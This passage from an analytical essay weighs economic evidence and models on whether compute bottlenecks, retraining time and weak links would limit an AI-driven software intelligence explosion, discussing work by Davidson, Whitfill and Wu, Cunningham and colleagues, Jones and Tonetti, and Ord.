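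Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He imagines trillions of maximally capable researchers joining a laboratory today, and finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than tenfold and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold, partly because they would get far more out of each experiment. Researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory, so estimates from manufacturing would overstate the bottleneck.

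Smaller and shorter experiments raise the number of experiments per unit of compute, which is the quantity X in the previous section's model. If they count as evidence for a higher ρ, they cannot also count as growth in X. Davidson notices this overlap when he discusses efficient experiments, and says one can either raise ρ or keep it the same and measure experiments instead of compute. He also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling and defend it.

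His preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He previously assumed exactly 0, which he now considers probably too high. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) still makes that assumption. It treats labour and compute as Cobb-Douglas inputs, so compute sets no ceiling. It does limit the speed-up in another way, by allowing no substitution between research tasks. If AI systems do 90% of the tasks almost instantly, people still have to do the rest, and the labour side of research speeds up at most tenfold. Because the model assumes ρ = 0, its results are not evidence for that value. Its author spent about 15 hours on it and says the assumptions could change.

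Davidson's 10% to 40% probability depends on a very demanding definition of a software intelligence explosion, which requires effective training compute to increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency now triples every year. If λ and β are both 1, a constant research effort adds the same amount to A each year, and today's effort adds about 1.1 times today's A per year. A 100,000-fold increase within a year would then take about 90,000 times today's effort. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort is that high only if ρ is above −0.06. Chan and colleagues' average values for λ and β lower this threshold only to about −0.08.

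Most of Davidson's preferred range would therefore rule out an explosion by his own definition if the number of experiments stayed fixed. His estimate makes sense only if better software also multiplies the number of experiments, or if research can advance with very few of them. A smaller burst of progress would be much easier to achieve. With ρ at −0.2, research could still run many times faster than today before reaching the ceiling. Davidson says it is hard to know whether he and Epoch AI really disagree about the final outcome.

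### An estimate from AI laboratories

Data on factories are a poor substitute for data on AI companies. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

They first work out what each value of σ would imply if AI systems could do all the work of human researchers. In the notation used here, algorithmic efficiency grows explosively on a fixed stock of chips

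- if λ > β, when σ is above 1;
- if (1−γ)λ > β, when σ equals 1;
- if β < 0, when σ is below 1.

If compute and research labor are complements, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But their model assumes that better algorithms do not make more experiments possible with the same compute (s = 0 in the previous section). A finding of complements would rule out an explosion only if that assumption also held.

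To estimate σ, they assume that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. The mix should then respond to prices according to

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. (This r is a price, unlike the return to research elsewhere.) If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ%. Chips became dramatically cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and laboratories responded by buying so much more compute that labour's share of spending fell. That is how firms behave when inputs are substitutes. The estimate of σ is 2.58.

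The other version of the model assumes that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. An experiment's price is then the price of compute multiplied by the size of those runs. The runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of an experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Yet labour's share of spending fell. Laboratories kept paying for more expensive experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which suggests that they had no good alternative. This version's estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

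The two versions get opposite results from the same purchases. The price of the input that competes with labour falls in the first version and rises in the second.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
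| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wage differences based on local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but when compute prices are calculated differently, the compute model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements. The standard error is about 0.12, so the data cannot rule out a value of 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow a speed-up of up to about 300 times. Even so, the case for strong substitution depends on uncertain assumptions about what laboratories paid for their chips.

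### Why the laboratory data cannot settle it

Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Only DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018 give reliable wages, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated the price of compute from cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each laboratory was using. When they allow for errors in the data, the standard error of the near-frontier estimate rises from 0.18 to 0.42. The approximate 95% interval extends up to 0.72 and includes both Oberfield and Raval's range and the value at which extra labour would be useless.

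Research compute is the weakest measure. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio of research to training compute, so this assumption keeps it constant. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

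Research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the near-frontier model. It is an explanatory variable, and it is also used to calculate the outcome, research compute per employee. The estimate of σ therefore depends entirely on how headcounts moved with prices after controlling for training compute, and it contains no separate information about research compute. The overlap also partly explains why the model accounts for 98% of the variation.

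This also weakens the main statistical argument for preferring the near-frontier model. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the compute model were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ, and the estimate changes completely. But when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, adding training compute to an equation that explains research compute would tend to change the estimate even if the compute model were right.

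The ratio of research compute to training compute is in doubt. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, would make research compute about nine times training compute instead of a third of it. The sources may define training differently. A constant error would not affect the estimate of σ, but there is no reason to think the ratio stayed constant while laboratories grew from small research groups into large companies.

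Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the effects of small changes, but estimating the effect of millions of AI researchers would still require extrapolation.

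### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also approach the question in a way that avoids having to know σ. Whatever limits research should show up in how much each improvement in AI actually speeds up research. They therefore ask whether the loop is strong enough now to sustain itself. It is if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
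- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7.

One estimate of the return to research divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers and the stock of chips have also roughly tripled each year, so research effort did too if inference for research was still a small part of spending. That gives a return of about 1, which is below the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. All of these figures are fragile. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of research papers miss ideas from other fields, while figures for a laboratory's own staff and compute miss research done elsewhere.

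The number of points comes from comparing models' index scores with their training compute. A model trained with 2.7 times more compute scores about 6.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which may be wrong if algorithmic progress mainly helps large training runs.

These two values give the 15% threshold mentioned earlier, 1/(1 × 6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

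The observed figure of 9% per point comes from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no productivity gain at the start of this period and a fourfold gain at the end, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is a generous self-report, and it was published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

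Staff productivity is also only part of research effort. If labour and compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the 9% productivity gain raises it by about 4%. However, the gain per point has probably risen since early 2025.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and changing only the estimate used gives the following results.

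| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers improvements to the whole process of building a model, while the threefold one covers only the main stage of training. If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. This does not show that it does so now, because the 9% is probably too high and research effort may have grown faster than threefold in the same years. But the gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty about either number. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they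 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues report some direct evidence on what extra AI labour can achieve. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which people had already improved many times. The human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Their results come from a single run, and they seem to have slowed because they ran out of ideas for easy improvements, not necessarily because they lacked compute. More capable agents might get much further.

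If labour and compute are complements, crossing the 15% threshold would not guarantee that the loop stayed above it. In the earlier worked example, with ρ at −0.4, a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour raises research effort to 4.85 times its starting level. Raising effort by another 15% would take roughly 500 times more labour. A further 15% increase would exceed the ceiling, so no amount of labour could achieve it unless the laboratory also got more experiments from its chips.

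## The case that bottlenecks move instead of disappearing

If a laboratory's AI researchers found ways to run far more experiments on the same chips, progress would speed up until something else limited it, such as a shortage of training data, the time a training run takes or a task that AI systems still did badly. People who hold the third view expect this to happen repeatedly. They can accept most of the first view's claims about ways around a shortage and still doubt that progress would keep accelerating.

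### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably help with some parts of building a model more than with others, and that this is likely to produce growth spurts. Their example has two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates attempts at a task, and a separate step then adjusts the model according to how well each attempt did. Since efficiency is the inverse of compute, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A1 and A2:

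1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

The following numbers are illustrative arithmetic. A1 and A2 both start at 2, so each process needs half a unit of compute.

| Step | A1 | A2 | Compute needed | Overall efficiency A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Process 2 improves a hundredfold | 2 | 200 | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| Process 1 improves tenfold | 20 | 200 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Process 1 improves tenfold again | 200 | 200 | 0.010 | 100 |

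The hundredfold improvement in process 2 doesn't quite double overall efficiency, because process 1 still needs its half unit of compute. Even if process 2 needed no compute, A could not exceed 2. A tenfold improvement in process 1 then raises A from 1.98 to 18. If the laboratory had made that improvement first, A would have risen only from 1 to 1.82, because process 2 would still have needed its half unit.

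Both sides of the debate can use this example. The reward for improving process 1 grows about as fast as Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change would predict, so researchers would have a strong reason to work on it. But that incentive doesn't guarantee that they can improve it. If AI systems are good at improving process 2 but can't help with process 1, the spurt ends at 2.

The feedback loop also weakens as the spurt goes on. Cunningham and colleagues hold A1 fixed and ask when overall efficiency would keep accelerating. Let p be the percentage by which A rises when A2 rises by 1%, which in this example equals process 2's share of the compute. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 after the hundredfold improvement. Let b be the percentage by which research on process 2 speeds up when A rises by 1%. If β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 1 for process 2, their condition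 becomes

b > (2 − p)/p

For progress to accelerate, the feedback strength b must exceed 1 with a single process, 3 with two processes that use equal resources, and about 200 after the hundredfold improvement. No plausible feedback is that strong, so acceleration can resume only if AI also speeds up research on process 1.

Which parts of AI research AI can improve probably depends on how easily it can check its results. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in making models run faster or getting better answers from a finished model than in designing new architectures. The first two can be tested quickly, but it may take a large training run to find out whether a new architecture works. If they are right, the improvements that remain after the early gains would tend to be the hardest to test.

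### A pause, a slowdown or a halt

A bottleneck that moves might briefly interrupt progress, slow it or stop it. All three can happen in the two-process example. Overall efficiency grows at the average of the two processes' growth rates, weighted by each one's share of the compute. The slower process gradually takes up more of the compute, so overall growth moves toward its rate. In the next table, process 2 always improves tenfold a year and only the progress on process 1 differs.

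| Progress on process 1 | A after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for two years, then tenfold a year (a pause) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 20 | 198 |
| 1.5-fold a year throughout (a slowdown) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| None at all (a halt) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the pause, AI systems learn to improve process 1 after two years, and A then grows nearly tenfold a year. In the slowdown, people keep improving process 1 at their own pace, so overall growth starts at 2.6-fold a year and falls towards 1.5-fold, however fast process 2 improves. A halt happens only if nobody can improve process 1 any further, perhaps because it is near a natural limit, as with chip code that already runs at half its maximum speed.

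The pause and the halt look identical for the first two years, so a laboratory that saw a spurt fade could not tell from its overall rate of progress which one it was in. It would need to know which process now used most of the compute and whether AI was any good at improving that process. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which types of algorithm benefit most from AI-assisted research, which would provide some of that information.

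The example also shows why estimates of r, the returns to research effort, may mislead. Researchers usually estimate r for AI software as a whole. If some components have high returns and others have low returns, the average describes the early part of a spurt better than the later part, when the low-return components matter most.

### The weak-links argument

Growth economists describe the same problem in terms of weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who used the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output depends on many complementary tasks (σ is below 1). If every task but one produced an infinite amount, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. With two tasks and σ equal to 0.5, the paper's formula is the same as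 the growth-spurt equation.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) presents a version in which machines can do a share b of all tasks and people must do the rest. As machines become plentiful, the human tasks limit output instead of the automated ones. But automation also lets workers move to the tasks that still need them, so each of those tasks gets more labour.

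If machines were unlimited and all tasks were equally important, output could reach at most the following multiples of what the same people could produce without machines.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if tasks cannot replace one another | Ceiling if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | None |

Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first few. When tasks cannot replace one another, going from no automation to 50% at most doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling tenfold. Trammell and Korinek also show that output grows exponentially if a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. If that fraction is half, for example, the ceilings in the middle column double every year. The bottleneck keeps moving, and growth continues at a constant rate.

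That resembles what has happened in the United States, where average income has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years despite electricity, engines and computers. Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines and workers on each task kept improving at their historical rates. In that case, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for the same tasks soon stopped helping much, and most growth came from relieving the next constraint.

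These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks were automated and when, a step they call heroic. Their forecasts also vary widely. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone.

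Jones (2026) makes the argument for a general audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

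How much a weak link holds back output depends heavily on σ. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports an illustrative calculation by Jones that output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The weak-links formula gives this figure for unlimited cognitive labour when σ is 0.2. Output would double with σ at 0.5 and rise fivefold with the 0.7 that Epoch AI took from manufacturing, though all of these are one-time gains.

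### Weak links inside a laboratory

The economy as a whole is a poor guide to how soon the last human tasks in AI research will be automated. Much of the economy's work is physical, and automating it requires robots, energy and land, whereas AI software research is done almost entirely on computers. An AI laboratory might therefore remove its last human bottleneck while most of the economy still had many.

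Choosing what to work on could plausibly be that last link, and it is the one Jones mentions. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an assessment in which Anthropic staff compared the company's models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a direction for a year's work. Still, the result suggests that judgement may not remain a human task indefinitely.

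If AI systems could do all the cognitive tasks, the ceilings in the last table would disappear. The weak-links argument would then apply to inputs that thinking can't supply directly, such as compute and elapsed time.

Removing the weak links in AI research might also leave the resulting systems limited in other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, because the feedback loop doesn't need the broad ones. Progress would then be very fast in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and slower in messier work. But narrow progress might also improve the broad capabilities. For example, a system built to do well on research benchmarks could discover how to make models learn from much less experience.

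### Time as an input

If each experiment depends on the result of the one before it, adding researchers helps only up to a point. Trammell and Korinek describe models of economic growth in which technical progress can only go so fast, however many people work on it, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another. In these models, automating research would bring the economy to that limit sooner, but progress would then continue at a constant rate. They add that better technology might raise the limit, though nobody yet knows by how much.

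In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the usual equations treat research as a smooth process in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to build its successor, or improve its own software, before the gain can contribute to further research. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes.

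Ord asks when capability could reach infinity by a definite date, as it does after eight months in Eth and Davidson's toy model of accelerating research. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doesn't expect any real system to have one, but the mathematics shows what drives the fastest kinds of growth. He proves that a singularity requires two things:

- Generation times must shrink so quickly that an endless series of them adds up to a finite time.
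- Capability must eventually pass every finite level as the generations go by.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other. If every generation takes three months, only eight fit in two years. Each multiplies capability by a finite amount, so capability after two years is finite, even if each generation improves on the last by far more than the one before did. But if generation times shrink fast enough, improvements of a fixed size are sufficient.

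Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which point computers would be infinitely fast. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of each doubling and the money and time needed to build factories.

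A series of shrinking times can add up to an infinite total. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. But the total grows so slowly that a million generations would take only about 14 times as long as the first. Progress can therefore fail Ord's test and still be explosive by any ordinary standard.

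### A shortest possible generation

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI might improve AI take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, improving the main stage of model training takes months, and rewriting the scaffolding around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of useful changes unless something also improved the underlying model. A slower loop would then limit progress.

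Once generation times could fall no further, growth would become exponential if each generation still improved capability by the same proportion. Suppose that each generation doubles capability, that the first takes 12 months and that each takes half as long as the one before. With no lower limit on generation time, capability would become infinite after 24 months. If no generation can take less than one month, capability rises 16-fold in the first 22½ months and then doubles every month. The growth rate then stops rising, but it is 12 times the initial rate, and capability increases about 4,000-fold each year.

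This is a slowdown only by comparison with the singularity. Ord expects something similar and describes four phases:

- In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially.
- In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work. Generation times fall and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
- In phase 2, research is fully automated and generation times are as short as they can be. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
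- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling in phase 3 might come from the laws of physics, the type of hardware or algorithm, or the available training data. Ord notes that this ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence possible, so an explosion could end without producing the best system anyone could build.

Phase 2 depends on each generation bringing the same proportional gain, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't establish. Under the research equation, the gains can grow instead. If λ = 1.4 and β = 1, close to the averages that Chan and colleagues used, and a better model supplies proportionally more research labour for the whole of the next generation, then the percentage gain per generation grows as A^0.4. After a 32-fold rise in A, a generation of the same length would bring four times the percentage gain. Growth would keep accelerating, but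 A would not reach infinity by any definite date. A lower limit on generation time therefore rules out a singularity under any returns to research, but it leads to steady exponential growth only if the percentage gains per generation stop increasing.

Shorter generations would also each need to achieve less. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires a 100,000-fold gain within a year, which would take an 18-fold gain from each three-month generation but only a 2.6-fold gain from each one-month generation.

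Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves at every later level of capability. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the beginning of one, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would stay finite at every date. The same caution applies to the 15% productivity threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, which describes the loop at only one moment. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

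He thinks none of this makes automated research safe. Even if it made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of human research would fit into each year.

### Can training be made faster?

The most obvious obstacle to shorter generations is the need to train a new model. Eth and Davidson argue that each training run could take a third as long as the last, which would shrink generation times much as in Solomonoff's example. Ord accepts the logic but expects researchers to reach a point where they can't shorten training any further.

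Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also finds that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, and estimates how long the delay would be.

Davidson's central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could be as few as two times or more than ten. Five doublings halve the time that researchers need to improve the software, but they don't shorten training if the laboratory uses them all to build a more capable model. The laboratory can then use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. Research and training now each take half as long, so the pace of progress doubles after six software doublings instead of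 five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Training matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. For example, if the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, with training it takes two.

Davidson also built a simple numerical model in which software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as it did when he wrote the note. In one version, better algorithms help immediately, and in the other they help only after further training.

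| Software doublings before the pace of progress doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | Months to infinity if the first run took 100 days | Months to infinity if it took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the numerical model, training makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run took 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long when it took 30. Davidson explains that this is much more than the 20% estimate because that estimate assumes laboratories will gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the model assumes that automation arrives suddenly, when runs are still long. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

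The numerical model doesn't isolate the effect of waiting time. The version with retraining spends half its compute on training, while the other version spends all of it on finding better algorithms, so part of the delay comes from having less compute for research. The model also adds new training to what the system already has instead of starting from scratch, which makes retraining less demanding than the note's title suggests. Because this training is continuous, there is no minimum length for a training run. The model can't be used to test Ord's main objection, since it assumes that the loop never meets a lower limit.

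The size of that limit matters more than whether it exists. Suppose training starts at 100 days and, as in Davidson's central estimate, the laboratory uses one of every six software doublings to shorten it. By the time software is 100,000 times more efficient, a run would take about 15 days. A practical minimum of two weeks would therefore hardly affect an explosion of that size. If the minimum is 50 days, training would stop getting faster once software had improved 64-fold. The laboratory could then use all further gains to make each new model better, but each would still take 50 days to train.

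Davidson's calculation assumes that a training run can be split across enough chips. If some steps must happen in sequence, a run that needs half the compute may take more than half the time, and he acknowledges that retraining could then slow an explosion much more. Training is also only part of a generation. When he wrote the note, major releases came one to two years apart, much longer than a training run. His estimate includes the time spent improving the software, but any testing or other preparation that researchers could not speed up would lengthen the shortest possible generation.

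## Can research get more experiments from the same chips?

Shorter training runs would let a lab build successors sooner, but its researchers would still need experiments to find out what to build. The exponent s measures how far efficiency gains turn into more useful experiments. With the average returns to research that Chan and colleagues used, progress keeps accelerating when compute is scarce only if s is above about 0.72.

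### Ways to save experiment compute

The most direct way to get more experiments from the same chips is to make the same calculations run faster. A training run repeats a few operations many times, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a short program called a kernel controls how the chip carries out each one. A better kernel gives the same answer sooner by reducing the time the chip spends waiting for data from its memory. Researchers can therefore test a kernel by timing it, without training a whole model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 advances that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them took negligible computation to develop, although some needed many chips at once for a short test.

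There is a hard limit to how fast a kernel can run, however, because a chip can do only so many operations per second and a given calculation needs a certain number of them. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. If that kernel accounts for half of a training run's time, doubling its speed shortens the run by a quarter. To go further, researchers have to find mathematics that needs fewer operations, then train models with it to check that they still learn as well.

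Researchers can also make the trials smaller. They train a series of models of increasing size, plot performance against compute and extend the line to the scale they care about. Three trials at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of a full run's compute use 1.11% of it in total.

Stopping bad trials early saves more compute. If a laboratory has 100 ideas, runs each trial for a tenth of its planned length, and then finishes only the ten most promising, it uses the compute of 19 full trials instead of 100. This works only if the ideas that look best early tend to be the ones that turn out best.

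Researchers with better judgement would run fewer unnecessary experiments. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of them spent about three days over Christmas trying roughly 30 ideas, only one of which worked. Even perfect foresight would have cut the number of ideas to test by a factor of only about 30.

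Finally, automated researchers could prevent or fix the faults that waste compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The company's Claude model traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

Together these savings could allow many times more useful experiments, but only smaller trials could keep needing less compute for as long as algorithms improve. In the long run, s therefore depends mostly on how large a trial must be for researchers to learn something from it about the largest models.

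### How large must an informative trial be?

The near-frontier objection holds that informative experiments must use a fixed share of a lab's compute, which means s is 0. If they only have to reach a fixed level of ability, s is 1.

The truth may lie in between, and a short piece of illustrative algebra shows how. Suppose that the effective compute an informative trial needs grows as the effective compute of the largest training run raised to the power θ. On fixed chips, the largest run's effective compute grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, so a trial comes to need A^θ times as much as before. Each hour of chip time also supplies A times as much. The number of trials therefore grows as A^(1−θ), which means that

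s = 1 − θ

In his note for Forethought, Davidson suggested that researchers could extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. The history of the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models, supports this. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, on a single machine with eight chips. That is about 0.3% of the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, is a more recent example. METR (2026), in an earlier classification of the speedrun's records, lists it among the ideas that originated in the speedrun. Developers have since adopted it widely, although the speedrun's model is far smaller than any frontier system.

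Barnett found that about half of the 36 advances would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A laboratory with 100,000 of these chips could run 12,500 experiments of that size at once.

Barnett's estimates cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that an advance built on, much of the later large-scale testing, and methods that leading companies keep secret. A small trial may be enough to discover an idea, but researchers need a much larger one to decide whether to risk a major training run on it.

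Extrapolation from small trials has also gone wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used experiments on language models to work out how developers should divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more training text, and they recommended too little text. DeepMind researchers corrected the recipe in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments. The two recipes were about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested, and the difference became large only beyond it.

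### Gains that appear at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied how common this pattern is. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain from known inventions. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well.

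Most of the tested changes made less than a twofold difference in efficiency. Together, all the changes, including the switch to the Transformer from an older architecture called the LSTM, made small models only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for the Transformer. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017 and at least 352 times at those of 2023. By contrast, a set of smaller changes made to the Transformer after 2017 helped about equally at every size.

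In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, which both help more at larger scale, contributed 88% of that gain, measured in doublings. The figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated trends far beyond the models they trained. They also did not test improvements in training data, and their study ends before the recent advances in reasoning models.

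Their result weakens Davidson's argument that a shortage of near-frontier experiments would already have slowed algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage grew at least fourfold between 2017 and 2023 because training runs got larger. Standard estimates count this growth as algorithmic progress, even though it required no new discoveries. Measured progress could therefore have stayed fast while a shortage of large experiments slowed the discovery of new methods. The Transformer's advantage would stop growing this way if the stock of chips were fixed.

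The problem for small trials is especially clear in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, where capabilities are C = min(A, T) · T and T is training compute. In a full run with 100 units of compute, a new method that raises A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000. In a trial with one unit, capabilities are 1 with either method. A trial would need more than 50 units to detect the improvement. This minimum rises in proportion to A, so informative trials need more compute as algorithms improve, and s is −1.

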